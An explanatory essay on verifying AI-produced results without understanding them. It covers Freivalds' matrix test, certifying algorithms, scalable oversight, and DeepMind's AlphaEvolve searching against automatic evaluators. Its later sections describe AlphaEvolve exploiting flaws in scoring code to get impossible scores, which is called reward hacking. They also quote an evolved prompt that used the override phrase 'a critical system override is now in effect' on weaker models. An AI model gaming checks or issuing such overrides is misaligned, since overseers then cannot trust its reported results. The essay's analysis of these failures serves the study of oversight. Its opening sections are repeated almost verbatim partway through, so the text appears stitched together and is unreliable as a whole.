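# Trusting AI results that can be checked but not understood

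## Checking a result without understanding it

People can check that a result is right without understanding why it is right, though they often do both at once. For example, Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that introductory courses on differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change, teach techniques for solving the equations without justifying the techniques. A student can still justify an answer by putting it into the equation and seeing whether it works.

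Artificial intelligence has made the difference between checking a result and understanding it matter in practice. AI systems now help to produce results that no person has followed. One is a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). How far anyone can rely on such a result depends on exactly what the check established.

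### Checkers, specifications and certificates

A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result without having produced it. It compares the result with a *specification*, the precise statement of what a result must satisfy. Even for a simple task, it is easy to write an incomplete specification. A sorting program's output, for example, must be in order and contain the same items as the input. A checker that tested only the order would accept an empty list. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of programs that prove their own answers, notes that checking the order is trivial and that the hard part is confirming that the output and input contain the same items.

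An *exact checker* accepts only results that meet the specification, barring faults in the checker. A *partial checker* tests only some of what is wanted. A *false accept* occurs when a checker accepts a wrong result.

Casting out nines is a good example of a partial checker. German schools used to teach this method for checking multiplication, and McConnell and colleagues find it already in al-Khwarizmi's medieval book on algebra. The person checking adds up the digits of each factor, repeating until one digit remains, then multiplies the two digits and reduces the answer in the same way. The result should match the reduced digits of the claimed product. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors reduce to 3 and 4, whose product, 12, reduces to 3, and 156 also reduces to 3. But the wrong answer 165 reduces to 3 too. The method never catches two swapped digits, because a sum does not depend on the order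 of its terms. A match therefore does not prove that the multiplication is right, although a mismatch does prove that it is wrong.

Most everyday checks are partial. Cook's *Automation and Validation* gives the example of confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, which is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Software testing is also partial, because programmers run a program on inputs whose right answers they already know and can rarely cover all the inputs it will receive.

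The producer of a result can sometimes supply a *certificate*, extra data that makes the result easy to check. McConnell and colleagues begin with a graph problem that can be restated in terms of people. An organiser wants to split a crowd into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they dislike. If a program finds such a split, the teams are the certificate, and the organiser can go through the list of dislikes and see that none falls inside a team. If the program reports only that no split exists, the organiser has nothing to check. A better program also outputs a ring made up of an odd number of people, each of whom dislikes the next, with the last disliking the first. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people, so the ring proves that no split exists.

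Every impossible case contains a ring of this sort, but the organiser does not need to know that, or how the program found this one. McConnell and colleagues require that the checker be simple and that the user easily see why the certificate proves the answer. The program that produced the answer can then be as complicated as anyone likes, well beyond the user's competence. Mehlhorn notes in his lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, that the program's owner could even keep it secret and publish only the checker. A mild drawback is that a rejection may mean only that the certificate was faulty, so a user will sometimes reject a correct answer.

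### Three things to understand

When people say that nobody understands an AI system's result, they may mean several things. It helps to distinguish between not understanding exactly what the result claims, not understanding why the claim is true, and not understanding the system that produced it, including its methods and typical mistakes.

From here on, *comprehension* means a person's grasp of why a result holds or works, not just the knowledge that it does. *Outcome verification* means judging a result by checking it, without examining how the system reached it. An organiser who has checked an odd ring of dislikes comprehends why the teams are impossible but may know nothing about the program. The programmer often knows every line of the code without knowing why this particular crowd cannot be split.

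Of the three, the claim is the hardest to do without. A person who relies on a check without knowing what it tested can be badly misled even if the check succeeds. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook found collision-avoidance software that its makers had formally verified, meaning that they had a mathematical proof that it met its specification. The specification assumed that two objects fly at precisely constant velocity and at precisely the same altitude. Cook observes that nobody would need collision-avoidance software if those assumptions held.

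### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a checker that a person can understand completely without knowing how anyone obtained the result. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To find each entry in the product of two square matrices A and B, one pairs the numbers in a row of A with those in a column of B, multiplies each pair and adds up the results. Suppose somebody with a faster computer returns a matrix C and claims that AB = C. That equation is the whole specification, and C comes with no certificate.

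The obvious way to check is to multiply A by B again and compare. Freivalds' test avoids this:

1. Draw a random column of numbers r, with one entry for each column of the matrices, tossing a fair coin to make each entry 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives another single column, and multiply A by that column. Call the outcome A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two columns agree in every place. Otherwise reject it.

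The second step computes Br first and then multiplies the result by A, which gives the same vector as (AB)r without multiplying two whole matrices. If C is correct, A(Br) equals Cr for every outcome of the coin flips, so the test never rejects a right answer.

The test, which compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of zeros and ones, can accept a wrong product C. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier returns rows (20, 21) and (42, 51), so every entry is off by one. If r = (1, 0), then A(Br) is (19, 43) and Cr is (20, 42), so the test rejects. It also rejects if r = (0, 1). If r = (1, 1), both A(Br) and Cr equal (41, 93), and if r = (0, 0), both are zero. The test therefore accepts this wrong answer for two of the four possible draws.

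For matrices of any size, the test accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/2. Alexandrova and Lei (2013) give the argument in *CSE525*, lecture notes from a University of Washington course on randomised algorithms. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d, in some row i and column j, that is not zero. The test misses the error only if multiplying D by r gives zero in every row, so it is enough to show that row i gives a nonzero total at least half the time. Suppose every coin except the one for place j has been tossed, and let s be the total for row i so far. The last coin leaves the total at s if it gives 0 and changes it to s + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero. Whatever the earlier coins gave, the last one therefore has at least an even chance of exposing the error.

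One round of the test is too weak to rely on, because a wrong result can pass it up to half the time. The checker can repeat the test with new random choices each time, which makes the rounds independent. If it accepts only when every round passes, each added round halves the maximum chance of accepting a wrong result.

Take matrices with 1000 rows and 1000 columns. The schoolbook method of recomputing the product needs a thousand multiplications for each of a million entries, 10^9 in all. One round of the test consists of three products of a matrix with a column, at a million multiplications each, so it costs 3 million. Twenty rounds cost 60 million, about a seventeenth of the work of recomputing, and wrongly accept with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The saving grows with the matrices. At 10,000 rows and columns, recomputing takes 10^12 multiplications and twenty rounds take 6 billion,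 a factor of more than 160. (Cleverer ways of multiplying matrices exist, and they narrow the gap for very large ones without closing it.)

The checker can become more certain with less computation than extra rounds would take by choosing the entries of r from a larger range. In arithmetic modulo a prime number, where only remainders count, each entry can be drawn from all the remainders instead of from 0 and 1, and the chance of a false accept in one round falls to one over the prime. With a prime above two billion, one round is more reliable than thirty rounds with entries of 0 and 1. *Maverick* (2026) uses this version to verify language-model computations that a user has handed to someone else's machines.

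By the definition above, Freivalds' test is still not quite an exact checker. Künnemann (2018) writes in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* that the test can never completely remove doubts about a product, and that the best known method without randomness is to multiply the matrices again. He shows that a checker that uses no randomness can detect a handful of wrong entries about as quickly as Freivalds' test does. It has difficulty with large numbers of errors that cancel one another, as the four errors did in the small example.

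A one-in-a-million chance of error hardly matters for most purposes, and I think another property of the test matters more.

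## Checking a result without understanding it

Checking a result means finding out whether it is right, while understanding it means grasping why. People often do both at once, as when a teacher follows a pupil's working line by line, but they can check a result without understanding it. Differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change, are a familiar example. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that introductory courses teach techniques for solving them without justifying the techniques. A student can still check an answer by substituting it into the equation.

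This separation now matters in practice because AI systems help to produce results that no person has followed. One is a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). How far anyone can rely on such a result depends on exactly what the check established, which takes a few definitions to state precisely.

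### Checkers, specifications and certificates

A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result without having produced it. It compares the result with a *specification*, a precise statement of what the result must satisfy. Even for a simple task, it is easy to leave out part of the specification. The output of a sorting program must be in order and contain the same items as the input, and a checker that tested only the order would accept an empty list. In *Certifying Algorithms*, a long survey of programs that prove their own answers, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) note that the order is trivial to check and that the hard part is confirming that the input and output contain the same items.

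An *exact checker*, if it works correctly, accepts only results that meet the specification. A *partial checker* tests some of what the user wants. A *false accept* occurs when a checker accepts a wrong result.

Casting out nines is a good example of a partial checker for multiplication. German schools used to teach it, and McConnell and colleagues find it already in al-Khwarizmi's medieval book on algebra. You add up the digits of each factor, repeating until one digit remains, then multiply the two digits and reduce the answer in the same way. The result should match the reduced digits of the claimed product. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors reduce to 3 and 4, whose product 12 reduces to 3, and 156 also reduces to 3. A mismatch proves that the multiplication is wrong, but a match does not prove that it is right. The wrong answer 165 also reduces to 3, and the method never catches two swapped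 digits, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Most everyday checks are partial. Cook's *Automation and Validation* gives the example of checking that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, which is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Software testing is also partial, because programmers run a program on inputs whose right answers they already know and can rarely cover every input it will receive.

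Sometimes the producer of a result can supply a *certificate*, extra data that makes the result easier to check. McConnell and colleagues begin with a graph problem that can be restated in terms of people. An organiser wants to split a crowd into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they dislike. If a program finds such a split, the teams are the certificate, and the organiser can go through the list of dislikes to check that none falls inside a team. If the program reports that no split exists, that answer alone gives the organiser nothing to check. A better program also supplies a ring with an odd number of people in it, each of whom dislikes the next, with the last disliking the first. This proves that the split is impossible, because the teams would have to alternate around the ring, which cannot be done with an odd number of people.

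Every impossible case contains a ring of this sort, but the organiser does not need to know that, or how the program found this one. McConnell and colleagues do require that the user can easily see why the certificate proves the answer, as well as that the checker is simple. The program that produced the answer can be arbitrarily complicated, well beyond the user's competence. Mehlhorn remarks in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that the program's owner could even keep it secret and publish only the checker. A mild drawback is that a rejection may mean only that the certificate was faulty, so a user will sometimes turn away a correct answer.

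### Three things to understand

When people say that nobody understands an AI system's result, they may mean, among other things, that nobody understands exactly what the result claims, why the claim holds, or how the system that produced it works and what mistakes it tends to make. It helps to keep these three apart.

From here on, *comprehension* means a person's grasp of why a result holds or works, not just knowledge that it does. *Outcome verification* means judging a result by checking it, without examining how the system reached it. An organiser who has checked an odd ring of dislikes comprehends why the teams are impossible, but may know nothing about the program that found the ring. The programmer often knows every line of the code but not why this particular crowd can't be split.

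The claim is the hardest of these to do without, because a person who doesn't know what a check tested can come away with a false belief even when the check is sound. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked at collision-avoidance software that came with a mathematical proof that it met its specification. The specification assumed that two objects fly at precisely constant velocity and at precisely the same altitude. Cook observes that nobody would need collision-avoidance software if those assumptions held.

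### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a checker for matrix multiplication that a person can understand completely without knowing how the result was obtained. Matrices are rectangular grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two square matrices A and B comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. Suppose somebody with a faster computer returns a matrix C and claims that AB = C. That equation is the whole specification, and C comes with no certificate.

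The obvious way to check is to multiply A by B again and compare. Freivalds' test avoids this:

1. Draw a random column of numbers r, as long as the matrices are wide, tossing a fair coin to make each entry 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives another single column, and multiply A by that column. Call the outcome A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two columns agree in every place. Otherwise reject it.

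The second step saves work by computing Br first and then multiplying the result by A. This gives the same vector as (AB)r without multiplying two whole matrices. If C is correct, A(Br) equals Cr whatever the coin flips were, so the test never rejects a correct answer.

The test can accept a wrong product. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the supplier instead returns C with rows (20, 21) and (42, 51), so every entry is off by one. If the coins give r = (1, 0), then A(Br) is (19, 43) and Cr is (20, 42), so the test rejects. It also rejects if r = (0, 1). But if r = (1, 1), A(Br) and Cr are both (41, 93), and if r = (0, 0), both are zero. The test therefore accepts this wrong answer on two of the four possible draws.

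The test accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Alexandrova and Lei (2013) give the argument in *CSE525*, lecture notes from a University of Washington course on randomised algorithms. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if multiplying D by r gives zero in every row, so it is enough to show that row i gives a nonzero result at least half the time. Suppose all the coins have been tossed except the one for place j, and let s be the total for row i so far. If the last coin gives 0, the total stays at s. If it gives 1, the total becomes s + d. Since d is not zero, at most one of these totals is zero, so the last coin has at least an even chance of exposing the error, whatever the earlier coins gave.

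That bound would be useless on its own, but the checker can repeat the test with fresh coin flips, which makes the rounds independent. If it accepts only when every round passes, each additional round halves the bound.

Take matrices with 1000 rows and 1000 columns. The schoolbook method of recomputing the product needs a thousand multiplications for each of a million entries, 10^9 in all. One round of the test consists of three products of a matrix with a column, at a million multiplications each, so it costs 3 million. Twenty rounds cost 60 million, about a seventeenth of the work of recomputing, and wrongly accept with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The saving grows with the matrices. At 10,000 rows and columns, recomputing takes 10^12 multiplications and twenty rounds take 6 billion, a factor of more than 160. (Cleverer ways of multiplying matrices exist, and they narrow the gap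 for very large ones without closing it.)

The checker can also lower the risk without adding rounds. If it works modulo a prime number, keeping only remainders after division by that prime, it can draw each entry of r from all the possible remainders instead of just 0 and 1. The chance of a false accept in one round then falls to one over the prime. With a prime above two billion, one round is more reliable than thirty rounds using 0s and 1s. *Maverick* (2026) uses this version to verify language-model computations that a user has handed to someone else's machines.

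By the definition above, Freivalds' test is still not quite an exact checker. Künnemann (2018), in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, writes that it can never completely remove doubts about a product, and that the best known method without randomness is to multiply the matrices again. He also shows that a checker without randomness can detect up to n wrong entries in an n × n product in nearly the same time as Freivalds' test. Such a checker can miss a larger number of errors if they cancel one another, as the four errors did in the small example.

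For most purposes, a risk of one in a million hardly matters. It matters more that the bound covers every wrong C, including one that a dishonest supplier designed to pass, as long as the supplier hands over C before the checker tosses the coins. A fixed check doesn't give this protection. In the small example, every row and column total of the wrong matrix is correct, and would stay correct if the entries were off by 5000 in the same pattern. The Huang-Abraham scheme checks matrix products with fixed totals like these, and *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) shows that infinitely many patterns of error satisfy all of them. Freivalds' test would be no better if the supplier knew the coin tosses in advance. For example, a checker that always used r = (1, 1) would accept the wrong matrix above every time.

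Someone who runs the test has to understand the claim, AB = C, and ought to follow the argument about the last coin. The calculation is the same whether a supercomputer worked out C or somebody guessed it. The test also doesn't show why the claim is true, but nobody needs the reasons here, since they amount to a billion small multiplications.

### Control without comprehension

*Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully judge themselves. The need for it grows as systems outpace their reviewers. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recounts a discussion among lab colleagues about AI coding assistants. One worried that models generate text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and move on. Another had noticed students who were sure they had found something but could not explain why or catch the errors in it.

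Checking seems to offer a way to control AI results without understanding them. Cook argues that an AI that does correct work 90% of the time could be very valuable if someone can identify the other 10%. With a good enough checker, the reviewer does not need to follow the reasoning or trust the system. Miranda applies this idea to mathematics. A researcher writes the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and leaves the proof to the computer. The human checks the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are far shorter than the proof and record what the human meant. Miranda concedes that checking these parts still takes real understanding, and that a valid proof of a wrongly translated statement is worse than no proof.

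This argument comes from a short essay that reports no experiment, and it rests on a large assumption, that mathematics can express most of what people care about. If it can, much of oversight comes down to asking the right question. Miranda thinks it can, and includes love. The matrix example gives some reason for caution. Freivalds' test works because one short equation captures everything anyone wants from the product, and because the bound on its errors holds no matter who supplies the answer. It is hard to say what could serve as that equation for a research plan or a tax reform.

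That leaves two questions. When does outcome verification work, so that a passed check shows what the person relying on it thinks it shows? And does it also work for tasks where nobody has such a checker?

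## How discovery systems search against an exact checker

Freivalds' test checks an existing answer, but a good checker can also help find one. When a check takes little compute and needs no person, a program can generate thousands of candidates, most of them bad, and keep the ones that score well. Google DeepMind has built several systems that work this way. Nobody has to trust or understand the part that generates the candidates, so these systems are good examples of what outcome verification can do alone, and of what happens when the checker is slightly too permissive.

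### The loop

In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in May 2025, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, makes the suggestions. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be crude, and an "evaluate" function that takes a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

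1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It gives these programs and their scores to the LLM and asks for a change to the parent.
3. It applies the change, which produces a child program.
4. It runs the evaluate function on the child.
5. It stores the child and its scores in the database, where a good score makes the child likelier to become a parent.

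The database also keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. If a full evaluation takes a lot of computation, the user can set a series of increasingly difficult tests, and a child that does badly on an early one does not go on to the harder ones.

The LLM does not have to be reliable. The mathematician Terence Tao, who took part in a large trial of AlphaEvolve, explains in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that most of the LLM's hallucinations score badly and drop out, while a few add enough diversity to get the search out of a dead end. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the report on that trial, describes cases where mixing in a weaker, cheaper model worked better than using only the strongest one. On one simple problem, the cheaper model improved on the published record for a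 few dollars of LLM use.

AlphaEvolve searches over programs, even when the user wants another kind of object. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible, but no three points all linked to one another and no ring of four. An ordinary search would add and remove links and watch the score. AlphaEvolve can instead change a program that builds the network or, in the mode the team used most, a program that searches for one. Each search program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, starting from the best network found so far, and its score is that of the best network it finds. One slow LLM call can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. The evolved search programs are hard to interpret, but a checker can examine the object they produce without the program.

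DeepMind's earlier systems used other generators. AlphaTensor, presented in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), treated the search for a matrix multiplication method as a single-player game. The player subtracts one product at a time from a table of numbers, and if the table reaches zero, the list of moves is a correct method. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that the system began with no knowledge of existing methods and rediscovered the famous ones before finding better ones. AlphaDev (2023) searched for shorter sorting routines in machine code. FunSearch, the direct ancestor of AlphaEvolve, already paired an LLM with an automatic evaluator, but it evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of LLM samples. AlphaEvolve changes whole files and needs thousands of samples.

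Others have since built open versions of the loop, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to companies, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes the same cycle, in which each candidate runs in an isolated test environment before its score enters the database. Google DeepMind (2026) lists uses in compilers, chip manufacturing and delivery routes as of May 2026.

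Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some of them already solved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the remaining 8. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

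### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, where the check is exact and short enough to describe completely. It checks a *scheme*, a recipe meant to work for every pair of matrices of a given size, whereas Freivalds' test checks one product of two particular matrices.

A scheme is a list of products and a rule for combining them into the entries of the answer. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B, with fixed weights. People count only the products, because the entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, and multiplying blocks takes far more computation than adding them.

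Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two 2 by 2 matrices can be multiplied with seven products instead of the standard eight. Let A have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and let B have rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of AB is af + bh. Strassen's scheme gets it by adding two of its seven products, a(f − h) and (a + b)h. The sum expands to af − ah + ah + bh, and the ah terms cancel. The scheme also uses both products in other entries, and this reuse saves a multiplication.

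A program can check the scheme by multiplying everything out and comparing each coefficient with its correct value. There are 16 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B. In the top right entry of the answer, af and bh should have coefficient 1 and the other 14 pairs should have 0. The answer has four entries, so there are 64 coefficients to compare. For 4 by 4 matrices, there are 256 pairs and 16 entries, which makes 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 should be 1 and the rest 0. Each coefficient is a sum with one term for every product in the scheme, so a scheme with 48 products has 196,608 terms. An ordinary laptop can add these up in no noticeable time.

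If all 4,096 coefficients match, the scheme and the true product are the same expression, so the scheme is correct for any entries. The calculation doesn't depend on how anyone found the scheme. A person who works through it can see every unwanted term cancel and still not know why this is possible with 48 products, or whether 47 would be enough.

The schoolbook method for 4 by 4 matrices uses 64 products. Strassen's scheme never swaps the order of two factors, so the letters a to h can stand for 2 by 2 blocks. Applying it to the blocks, and then again to each of the 7 block products, gives 7 × 7 = 49 products. Novikov and colleagues write that for 56 years nobody had a scheme with fewer in ordinary arithmetic. Methods with fewer multiplications do exist, but they don't carry over to blocks. AlphaTensor had reached 47, but only in arithmetic with just 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. The same check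 works there, but a leftover coefficient of 2 counts as zero, so a scheme that passes may still fail for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 48 products and complex numbers, which extend the ordinary ones with a square root of −1.

The gain over Strassen's method is modest. The 48-product scheme, applied recursively five times, multiplies two 1024×1024 matrices using about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1,074 million for the schoolbook method.

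AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by evolving a search method rather than writing them down directly. It started from a standard numerical method that adjusts the coefficients little by little until the scheme nearly works. It scored each version on the smallest number of products that version reached and the share of random starting points from which it got there. After 15 changes, the evolved program added random noise at several points and penalised coefficients that were far from whole or half numbers.

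Those penalties matter because a numerical method ends with coefficients like 0.4998, which make the resulting scheme only nearly right. For some matrix sizes, there are approximate schemes that use fewer multiplications than any known exact scheme and get as close as one likes to the true product, by using huge coefficients that almost cancel. A checker that allowed small errors could reward a search for finding one of these approximate schemes. Novikov and colleagues therefore had the evaluator round every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before checking the scheme, so that small arithmetic errors could not affect whether it passed.

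In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas and Pernet (2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers by finding a symmetry of the problem that turns the complex scheme into one with only fractions as coefficients. The new scheme works in any number system where 1 + 1 is not 0. As of August 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, listed a scheme with 47 products as an open problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* and invited submissions. Submissions must be exact, so a solver has to write "1/2" because the checker refuses "0.5". Epoch AI also notes a risk that somebody might solve the problem with more computing power alone, without gaining any mathematical insight.

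Users also want a scheme to be numerically accurate, but matching coefficients doesn't test this because it isn't part of the specification. Computers usually multiply matrices with rounded numbers, and two exactly correct schemes can differ in how much the rounding errors grow. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* offers another 48-product scheme for this reason.

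### What a pass establishes

Matching coefficients proves that a scheme works for infinitely many matrices. Most problems in the trial by Georgiev and colleagues required only a single object that meets some conditions. The kissing number, for example, is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Checking the arrangement shows that 593 is possible but not whether 594 is, and the best proven upper limit is 868.

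Such an object can be incomprehensible. One problem in the trial is to find how close a function built in a certain way can come to having a flat top, measured by a constant that cannot exceed 1. The best published example gave 0.88922. AlphaEvolve quickly reached 0.8962, and later 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps that Georgiev and colleagues describe as highly irregular and difficult to plot. The bound can be checked without seeing any pattern in the function, because it follows from arithmetic on the 50,000 step heights.

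A problem about polynomials shows the limits of evidence from examples. The team wanted to know for which pairs of numbers a certain inequality holds for every polynomial of a given kind. A single polynomial that breaks the inequality for a pair rules out that pair. The team thought they already knew the answer and expected the search to rule out every other pair, but it kept failing to rule out some of them. When they looked at the polynomials it had produced, they saw that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the conditions, and that the region of pairs where the inequality holds was probably larger than they had thought. Because a failed search for counterexamples is not a proof, they could only conjecture the larger region. Another mathematician, Tang, later proved the two inequalities behind the conjecture.

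Testing can also amount to proof if the tests cover every case. Suppose a routine sorts three items using only comparisons and moves. Its behaviour depends only on how the items compare, and there are 13 possibilities: six orders when all three differ, six with one tie, and one where all are equal. A routine that passes those 13 tests will sort any three items. The matrix check works the same way. Running a scheme on the 256 pairs of matrices that each contain a single 1 and are otherwise zero gives exactly the 4,096 coefficients. Passing these tests proves the scheme correct for all other matrices only because a scheme consists only of fixed sums and products.

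*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, reports that FunSearch found bin-packing rules that beat widely used ones. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must immediately put each into a bin, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch scores a rule by packing sample lists of items and counting the bins, so a rule that scores well might still do badly on a different list, such as one with many tiny items. Mathematicians have proved that the old rule of putting each item in the first bin with room never uses more than 1.7 times the minimum number of bins. A good average on sample lists doesn't guarantee any such limit for a new rule.

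Georgiev and colleagues searched for small *Kakeya sets*, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The size of the grid depends on a prime number. They scored each construction on many large primes, hoping it would work for infinitely many. In three dimensions it seemed to, so they asked Deep Think, another Google system, for a proof and a formula for the size of the set, and compared the formula with sizes they had computed. In one instance another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to read and check the proof themselves.

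These checks don't test whether a result is new. Tao says the team thought AlphaEvolve had made a noticeable improvement in four dimensions, then found essentially the same construction in an earlier paper by Bukh and Chao. The team doesn't know whether the system drew on that paper or arrived at the idea independently.

### When the evaluator is inexact

Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid any incorrect suggestions from the LLM. That claim is fair for the matrix schemes, but it depends on the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions, and Tao calls the system extremely good at finding exploits in the checking code.

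The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried involves the areas under curves, which the scoring program estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every time it ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the estimate to get an impossibly high score. As a simplified example, suppose a scorer estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A curve that is 1000 high in a very narrow band around each of those points and zero everywhere else has almost no area, but the scorer reports 1000. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again they would allow only functions made of steps of fixed width and limited height. The area under such a function is a sum of rectangles, so the scorer can calculate it exactly.

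Here the cheating was easy to spot because mathematicians had already proved that the constant is at most 0.411. The best known example gave about 0.37, so a flaw that raised the score to only 0.40 would have looked like a discovery.

Another problem asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in practically the same place, which made their distances close enough to pass. For example, if four corners cluster at each tip of a triangle, every corner has four others at almost the same distance, but the shape is practically a triangle. A finer tolerance would only make the points cluster more tightly. Tao's remedies are exact arithmetic, which keeps fractions as fractions, and interval arithmetic, which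 computes a range certain to contain the true value.

The *moving sofa* problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A candidate describes the shape and its position at a list of moments, so a naive checker could miss the sofa passing through a wall between two of them. The researchers using AlphaEvolve wrote a scorer that counts only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa and found new ones for variants such as a three-dimensional corridor. Such a scorer will undervalue some good shapes, but that is a much smaller problem than overvaluing bad ones.

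Exact checkers are often slower. For a problem in Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, the team compared a fast checker they call leaky, which used rounded numbers, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Sometimes a theorem can make up for rounding errors instead. In the kissing number problem, the computer's rounded coordinates usually leave a tiny overlap between spheres. Once the total overlap fell below about 10^−20, simple mathematical results were enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

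An LLM is a particularly loose evaluator. AlphaEvolve lets users add an LLM's grades for hard-to-define qualities, such as simplicity, to the score. In a side experiment, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs solve logic puzzles by questioning weaker LLMs. Readers of Tao's post noticed the wording of one question that got a perfect score. It contained a claim that "a critical system override is now in effect" and an instruction to answer only with the truth, followed by a question about whether the prize was behind one particular door.

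Each of these repairs needed someone who understood the problem well enough to see that the high score was wrong and to know what a better scorer would measure. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but they are experts in neighbouring fields and got better with practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer the system towards valid solutions.

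### How many accepted results are right

The damage that a loose checker does depends on how rare right answers are. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, and e the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts. Assume that it accepts every right one. The accepted candidates then consist of the right ones, a share p of the total, and the false accepts, a share (1 − p)e. The probability that an accepted candidate is right is

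p / (p + (1 − p)e).

Suppose a search produces a million candidates and one in a thousand is right, so 1,000 are right and 999,000 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right candidate and 1% of the wrong ones lets through 9,990 wrong candidates. Only 1,000 of the 10,990 accepted candidates are right, about 9%, even though the checker is correct on 99% of all candidates. If it instead accepts one in a million of the wrong candidates, it lets through about one, and about 99.9% of the accepted candidates are right.

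For hard problems, the fraction of candidates that are correct, p, is much smaller than one in a thousand. For an accepted result to be 99% likely to be correct, the checker's chance of accepting a wrong candidate, e, must be about a hundredth of p. A checker good enough for marking homework, where most answers are right, can therefore be useless for a search in which nearly every candidate is wrong.

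The value of e depends on which wrong candidates the checker sees, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the checker. Suppose that one wrong candidate in 10,000 hits a flaw in the scorer. With p = 0.001, about 91% of accepted candidates are right. But a search that tries 100,000 candidates will hit the flaw about ten times. Those programs get excellent scores and become parents, and many of their children inherit the code that exploits the flaw. If half of the wrong candidates in later generations exploit it, e is 0.5, and only about 0.2% of accepted candidates are right, with the same checker and the same p.

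These numbers are invented, and in a real search p also changes, because real progress raises it. But the mathematics limits how well a valid candidate can score, and a candidate that exploits a flaw can often exceed that limit. Once any such false candidates exist, keeping the best scorers favours them. The same thing happens when the candidates are programs that have to pass tests, where people call it reward hacking.

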